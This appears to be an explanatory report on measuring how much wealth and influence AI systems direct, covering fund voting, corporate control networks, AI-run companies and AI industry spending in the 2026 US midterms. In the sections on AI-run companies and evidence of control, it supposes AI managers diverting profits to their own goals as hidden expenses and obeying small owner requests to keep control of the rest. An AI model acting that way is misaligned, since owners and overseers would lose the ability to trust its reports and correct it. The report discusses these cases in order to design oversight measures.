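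Mallow (2019), of BlackRock, replies that asset managers are minority shareholders who act for clients and have limited control over companies. He points out that some critics say index funds have too much influence, while others say they use too little of it. Both criticisms can be right, because inaction also affects results. If the Big Three cast 25% of the votes and all support management, a challenger needs two thirds of the remaining votes to win.

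Fund investors have little say in how managers vote the funds' shares. *Stewardship Theater* proposes that regulators require managers to ask investors for their views and reflect those views in their votes.

### A map of global corporate control

Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, tried to measure who controls the world's large companies. They took 43,060 transnational corporations from a 2007 database of about 30 million companies and shareholders, and followed every chain of ownership leading to or from those corporations. The resulting network had about 600,000 companies and shareholders and a million ownership links.

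To turn ownership into control, their main method gives full control of a company to anyone who owns more than half of it, and none to its other shareholders. Let C_ij be the control that shareholder i has over company j, and v_j the company's revenue. The shareholder's network control c_i is:

c_i = Σ C_ij v_j + Σ C_ij c_j

Both sums run over all companies j. The first covers the revenue of companies that i controls directly, and the second covers whatever those companies control in turn. For example, a family might own 60% of firm B, which owns 60% of firm C. If each firm has revenue of 100, the family's ownership corresponds to 60 of B's revenue and 36 of C's, or 96 in total, but its network control is 200. Vitali and colleagues also corrected for companies that own parts of each other, because the formula would otherwise count the same control repeatedly.

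"The Network of Global Corporate Control" reports that 737 shareholders, or 0.6% of the total, had 80% of the control over transnational corporations' revenue. A closely connected core of 147 corporations had nearly 40%, and about three quarters of the core were financial firms. The top holders had about ten times as much control as their wealth would suggest. Two other rules for assigning control gave 763 and 648 holders, so the result does not depend much on the 50% threshold.

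Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, cite a 2018 estimate that fewer than 2% of shareholders controlled more than 80% of the capital of listed companies. They also warn that fixed thresholds can miss the influence of minority shareholders whose votes are decisive.

Newspapers reported the 2011 result as proof that 147 companies ran the world. Faust (2014), in *Global Corporate Control*, objects that the map counts shares belonging to banks' customers as the banks' own. Barclays ranked first because it owned a large fund manager, which it sold to BlackRock in 2009. If Barclays had failed, as 34th-ranked Lehman Brothers did in 2008, the savers in those funds would have kept their assets.

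Faust also doubts that banks tell their fund managers how to vote, because the interests of banks and funds can conflict, for instance when a fund wants to limit bankers' bonuses. He suspects some double counting too, because State Street, which ranks fifth, keeps shares in custody for other funds.

Vitali and colleagues, more careful than the headlines, acknowledged a dispute over whether financial firms use the control that comes with their shares, and said no study had shown whether the core ever acted as a bloc. Faust's objection makes a coordinated group of rulers much less plausible. It also confirms that wealth and votes can belong to different people, since savers owned the shares but fund managers could vote them.

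### AI in voting, trading and shopping

Many fund managers also delegate part of the work of voting to proxy advisers, firms that study company proposals and recommend how to vote. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business dropped the two largest, ISS and Glass Lewis, and switched to its own AI system, Proxy IQ. Fortune (2026) describes this as the first such move by a major asset manager. Private Banker International's *JPMorgan ends proxy advisers* reports that Proxy IQ analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers, so people can still disagree.

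The amount of wealth this affects is hard to estimate. Fortune puts JPMorgan's client assets at more than $7 trillion, while ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* gives over $4.5 trillion. The larger figure probably includes assets that JPMorgan looks after but does not manage. Both figures overstate the wealth affected, because Proxy IQ covers only votes at US companies and clients also own bonds and foreign shares. Counting the whole $7 trillion as AI-directed would have raised AI's measured share of the world's roughly $600 trillion of wealth by more than one percentage point in a month.

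Trading volume can overstate the influence of automated trading. Computer programs have placed a large part of the orders on US stock exchanges for years, but many hold shares only briefly. A program that buys and sells $1 million of shares 100 times in a day generates $200 million of trading, yet its operator may own none of those shares that night. The trades can affect prices, but they don't give the operator a vote at the next shareholder meeting.

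Advice can move a lot of money without any formal transfer of control. Suppose 10 million people with $50,000 each ask the same AI model where to invest. If a change in the model leads them to move 2% of their savings, that shifts $10 billion, even though each person approved the decision.

AI agents can also shop and pay on people's behalf. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a user can sign a digital mandate with conditions such as a price limit, and the agent can then buy without asking again. Official statistics do not separate these purchases from the ones people make themselves. The distinction could become important because consumer spending is about 70% of US output and one of the main ways people steer the economy.

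### Relative disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have less and less influence over the economy. They might live on investments or government payments while AI systems make most economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

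The table shows how relative disempowerment could look in an economy where people legally own everything.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth that people own | 100 | 400 |
| Wealth that people direct | 90 | 100 |
| Wealth that AI systems direct | 10 | 300 |
| Human share by legal ownership | 100% | 100% |
| Human share by who directs the wealth | 90% | 25% |

People own four times as much as before and direct slightly more, but AI systems direct most of the economy. The economy is thriving by conventional measures, though much of its growth might go into computing for purposes that people do not share or understand.

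Competition could cause owners to lose control of their companies to AI without anyone seizing it. If AI makes faster and better decisions, a company whose managers check each one may lose business to a company that does not. Each company then has a reason to reduce its checks, even if all their owners would prefer to keep them.

Governments could change in a similar way. They now depend on citizens for taxes, so they have reasons to educate them and keep their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if AI companies paid most taxes, governments would become more like "rentier states", which live on oil or other resource income and depend less on their people. Redistribution would keep households wealthy, but it would also give the state more power over them.

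Oil income does not always weaken democracy. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it remains one. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers. AI could replace them in all these roles, so Norway's experience is only modestly reassuring.

### Companies run by AI under a human owner

*How to Count AIs* proposes a new legal form for AI-run companies, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. A public registry would list its human owners, who would normally risk only the money they had invested.

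An owner would give an AI manager a digital key that lets it act for the company. The manager could give other AI agents more limited permissions, such as spending up to $100, and cancel those permissions later. Banks and suppliers would check each permission against the registry. The law would treat every action taken with a valid key as the company's own, so a manager that trusted the wrong agent could lose the company's assets.

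In national accounts, an A-corp would look like any other company with human shareholders. The accounts would not show that AI ran it, or whether the AI spent any of the company's money for its own purposes. *How to Count AIs* suggests that an owner who disliked such spending could take the assets as dividends and close the company. But if the AI performed well, the owner might let it use some of the company's resources as a kind of salary.

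Such a salary could make AI's wealth almost invisible. Imagine an A-corp that earns 10 a year, in a market where investors pay 20 times annual profit. If the AI spends 2 a year on its own goals, profit falls to 8 and the company is worth 160 instead of 200. The spending appears in the accounts as a business expense. There are at least three ways to count the AI's share:

- **By legal ownership,** the AI has nothing, and people own the full 160.
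- **By whose goals the money serves,** the AI has an income of 2 a year, worth 40 at the same multiple, or a fifth of 200.
- **By who makes the daily decisions,** the AI has the whole company.

The second method fits Christiano's 2014 model best but is the hardest to apply, because someone has to work out which expenses serve the owner.

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude manage a small shop in its office. Claude lost money, partly because it gave discounts to staff who asked for them. Losses are easy to notice, but an owner might never question a manager that made good profits and spent some of them on its own projects.

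*How to Count AIs* considers the objection that A-corps would speed up human disempowerment. It replies that the gains from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps, exclude them from critical industries, or let them grow only if they had a good record. These remedies require governments that still answer to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI could undermine that accountability.

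### When delegation adds to influence

People can delegate a decision without losing control of it. Someone who hires a lawyer usually gets more of what they want, because the lawyer knows the law and follows instructions. The same could be true of an AI manager if its owner can understand what it is doing, give it instructions and dismiss it. If the manager is aligned, its abilities add to the owner's influence.

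AI might restore some of the influence that small shareholders have lost. Few people have time to study the proposals at every company they own shares in, but an AI agent could read them all and vote according to its owner's views. Brav and colleagues found that individuals owned 26% of the average company's shares. At the turnout they measured, those shares account for only about 10% of the votes cast. If agents voted all of them and nobody else changed their behaviour, that figure would rise to about 27%. Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose AI delegates that would faithfully represent people's interests and keep up with other AI systems.

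These agents might be less independent than they appear. If most of them used the same company's model, that company could gain voting power like that of the Big Three now. Savers would also need a way to vote the shares inside their index funds, since their agents can't vote those shares if the fund manager keeps the right to do so.

The right to dismiss a manager is also of little use if the manager acts faster than its owner can respond. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. Knight's executives had formal authority over the software throughout, but staff needed about 45 minutes to stop it, and by then the firm had lost about $460 million.

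The right to dismiss a manager can also be weakened if using it is expensive. If an AI manager earns 10% a year and the best human alternative earns 5%, dismissing the AI costs the owner of $1 million about $50,000 a year. The AI could use almost half of its return for its own goals, and the owner would still earn more by keeping it. Competition from better-aligned AI managers would limit how much the AI could divert, so an owner's influence depends partly on the alternatives available.

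### Evidence of real control

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the fraction of companies' major decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount AI spends without supervision. They would also count AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital. These figures would measure how much people delegate, but not whether they could take the decisions back.

The rate at which owners overrule AI is informative but ambiguous. If portfolio managers follow an AI's voting recommendations 98% of the time, they may agree with it or may have stopped checking. One way to find out is to have them choose their own votes on a random sample of proposals before they see the recommendations. If they disagree with the AI on 10% of the sample at first and 2% after seeing its recommendations, the AI has changed about 8% of their votes. Some of those changes may be improvements,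 so the managers would also need to review them later with more time and independent advice.

Owners could more directly test their power to withdraw by taking out part of their money without warning, or by giving an instruction that lowers profits, such as selling shares in a company they consider unethical. Prompt obedience would be good evidence that they control ordinary decisions. It would be weaker evidence that they would have control in a crisis, because an AI with other goals might obey small requests to keep control of the rest of the money.

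A useful statistic of AI-managed wealth would need much more than a total.

| What it would record | Mistake it would help to avoid |
|---|---|
| The final owner and every manager in between | Counting the same shares twice, or crediting them to a bank |
| Whether AI advises, acts within limits or acts alone | Treating all of JPMorgan's client assets as AI-directed |
| Which powers the AI has, such as voting, trading or spending | Treating a say in one decision as control of the whole asset |
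| Which model the AI uses and who supplies it | Treating thousands of copies of one model as independent managers |
| How quickly the owner can withdraw, and at what cost | Treating a formal right as a usable one |
| How often owners overrule the AI or withdraw, and whether it complies | Assuming that owners who never intervene are satisfied |
| What the AI spends on goals of its own | Recording AI's gains as ordinary business costs |

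Regulators could collect some of this by adding to existing reports. Large US investment managers already report their shareholdings every quarter, and funds report their votes every year, so regulators could add a question to those forms about whether AI made the decision. *How to Count AIs* proposes a registry that would identify A-corps and their owners. Regulators would find it much harder to get reliable records of refused instructions and private spending, particularly if the AI systems involved also kept the company's books.

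## Money in elections: what AI wealth bought in the 2026 US midterms

Unlike shareholders, who vote in proportion to their shares, citizens get one vote each, however rich they are. To influence an election, owners of wealth have to pay for advertising, support candidates or win over officials directly. The 2026 US midterms were the first general election in which owners of AI wealth tried this on a large scale.

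### Does policy follow wealth?

Earlier research suggested that the rich get their way in American politics. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, compared what Americans wanted with what their government did. The Journalist's Resource notes that their data covered 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002. For each proposed policy change, they checked whether the government adopted it within four years, and estimated three sets of preferences:

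- **Average citizens:** support among people in the middle of the income distribution, based on opinion polls.
- **Affluent citizens:** support among people at the 90th percentile of income, who earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars.
- **Organised groups:** the balance of opinion among 43 powerful lobby groups and industries, measured as ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1). Here F is the number in favour and O the number opposed, and groups with only a mild preference count as half.

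The table shows how much the estimated chance of adoption rises as each group moves from its least to its most favourable position.

| | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Organised groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens' effect almost disappears when the model includes the other two groups, though they seem influential when it leaves those groups out. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when only a fifth of affluent citizens favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four fifths did.

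Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the other 185, policy matched what the rich wanted 53% of the time and what the middle wanted 47% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Gilens and Page call the agreement "democracy by coincidence", because ordinary people may get what they want only when richer people want it too.

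Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) points out that when two groups' opinions are so similar, it is hard to tell from a regression which group the government followed. Bashir ran the same test on simulated data and found that it tended to greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens. The full model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

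The data are a poor guide to the very rich. A household with an income of $146,000 a year has little in common with the founder of an AI company, and the data end before a 2010 Supreme Court decision that let companies spend unlimited amounts on elections.

### Who spent the money

Most AI money in the midterms went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) describes three sets of groups.

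| Groups | Aim | Main funders |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, and one federal law that overrides state AI laws | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) |
| Public First | Binding safety rules for leading AI developers | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and its researchers |
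| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Making AI industry money a political liability | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors |

Using election filings up to 6 November, Gage puts spending at $27.9 million by the industry's side and $44.4 million by groups that favour regulation. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and investors gave over $180 million to political groups, a figure that counts donations rather than the groups' spending on candidates. It includes Anthropic's gifts. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, and Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that the company barred the use of its donations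 on elections.

### What happened in the races

The most expensive contest was the June primary for New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, sought the Democratic nomination. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated its main target but did not gain an ally.

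In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. It spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Republicans the group backed in close House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the news site Transformer, Hashim (2026) judged that the industry's groups had failed while the safety groups "won big". But Democrats did very well everywhere, gaining more than 40 House seats, and the results for individual candidates suggest that party mattered more than AI money. The table covers the general election candidates Gage names and leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

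| Backed by | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Of these 13 candidates, 12 fit the pattern of Democrats winning and Republicans losing, while eight fit the pattern of the safety side's candidates winning and the industry's losing. In Florida's 25th District, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the industry's Democrat beat the safety side's Republican.

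All 11 of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together's targets lost. Both targeted Jon Husted in Ohio, so the 11 targets were only ten different people. The Democratic wave could explain the defeats of the nine Republicans among them, but not that of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

### Campaign money changes few votes

Even without the wave, the money might have made little difference. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail, and estimated that it has about zero effect on average on whom people vote for in general elections. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested television advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on about 34,000 people and found that seeing one shifted vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points, which can decide only a very close race.

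In general elections, voters already know which party they prefer, so a new advertisement gives them little reason to switch. Primary voters can't choose by party, and Kalla and Broockman found signs of larger effects in primaries. But in New York, the candidate with more AI money behind him lost.

The $79 million from AI groups was also only about 1% of the money in the election. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) counts $3.69 billion of outside spending on House and Senate races and $3.33 billion raised by the candidates.

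The cryptocurrency industry spent more, with similar results. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the industry spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. The industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, advertised a success rate of about 92%. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

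### AI money opposed AI money

Another reason the industry got so little is that AI fortunes funded both sides. The groups favouring regulation spent about 61% of the $72.3 million in Gage's count. Some of that money came from unions and ordinary Democratic donors, but much came from people who got rich building AI.

Individual companies were also split. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that donors to the safety side included an OpenAI researcher. Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

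The side that spent more in the midterms also did better, so the results are weak evidence that wealth failed to influence the elections. They are stronger evidence against adding up AI investors' wealth as if it served a single purpose. Two equal fortunes that fund opposing campaigns may have little combined effect on the result, but adding up their wealth would count them as having twice the influence of one.

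### The industry's cause was unpopular

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that 26% of voters have positive feelings about AI and 46% have negative ones. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These votes are better evidence of what voters think about AI than the congressional results, because people were voting directly on data centres rather than choosing between candidates from different parties.

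The industry's groups seem to have noticed this. Just before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Many of their advertisements weren't about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement, and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

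Commentators disagree about how much AI changed votes for Congress. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits the Democrats' victories to anxiety about technology. Hashim thinks AI did not decide most people's votes. The exit poll probably overstates AI's importance, because people can call many issues major when asked about each one.

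### Lobbying and access

Money may work better on officials than on voters. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. The member of Congress or chief of staff took part 12.5% of the time when the office was told that the attendees were donors, compared with 2.4% when it was told only that they were constituents.

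Meeting with a member of Congress doesn't guarantee a donor that member's vote. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three quarters of the tests, contributions had no significant effect or seemed to move votes against the donor's interests.

The AI industry's lobbying had mixed results. Federal disclosures for 2025 show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Many AI companies and investors wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

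AI companies did better with the president, whose inauguration they had helped pay for. Campaign Legal Center argues that these gifts clearly gave them influence over policy. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* links the order to David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's AI adviser. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* says the order defies the will of voters in both Republican and Democratic states.

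An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a ban on state AI rules had to go through Congress. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* explains that Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to pass one through the normal process. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for overriding state rules, but the industry was still campaigning for a federal law at the midterms.

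State lobbying partly succeeded. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to weaken it, including by cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Companies that want to avoid regulation also benefit from how hard it is to change policy, since they often need only to delay new rules. In Gilens and Page's data, even policy changes that 80% of the public supported happened only about 43% of the time.

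Money can also work as a threat. White attributes much of the crypto groups' power in Congress to lawmakers' fear of them. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor, told Curi that he gave to candidates open to AI regulation because he feared a wealthy opponent would frighten politicians into silence. Such a threat can work without anyone spending the money, so campaign filings would not show it. Groups can also lose this power easily. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the AI industry's groups less after November, and thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely.

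### How far the midterms count against wealth as a measure

The owners of AI companies spent almost none of their wealth on the midterms. The $79 million that AI groups spent is about 0.002% of the $3.4 trillion combined value of Anthropic and OpenAI. All candidates and outside groups in the House and Senate races together spent about $7 billion, which is less than 5% of the cash and credit Anthropic alone had at the end of September. An AI company could have paid for a campaign many times larger, and the midterms do not show what such a campaign would have achieved.

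But a lack of money did not hold the industry back. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent, and Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. People who could have spent far more had decided that it would not help. Crypto's defeat in Ohio, where it spent $64 million, also suggests that a larger budget would not have saved an unpopular cause.

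The case is therefore quite strong evidence against the idea that influence over elections rises in proportion to wealth. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that wealth brings influence over officials, since the industry got an executive order that voters would probably have rejected.

A wealth count can also miss much of the influence people have through voting. The poorer half of American households owns 2.3% of household wealth but can cast roughly half of the votes. Their votes can even change the value of what the rich own. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that technology shares fell sharply after the election because investors feared that the new Congress and state governments would slow data centre construction.
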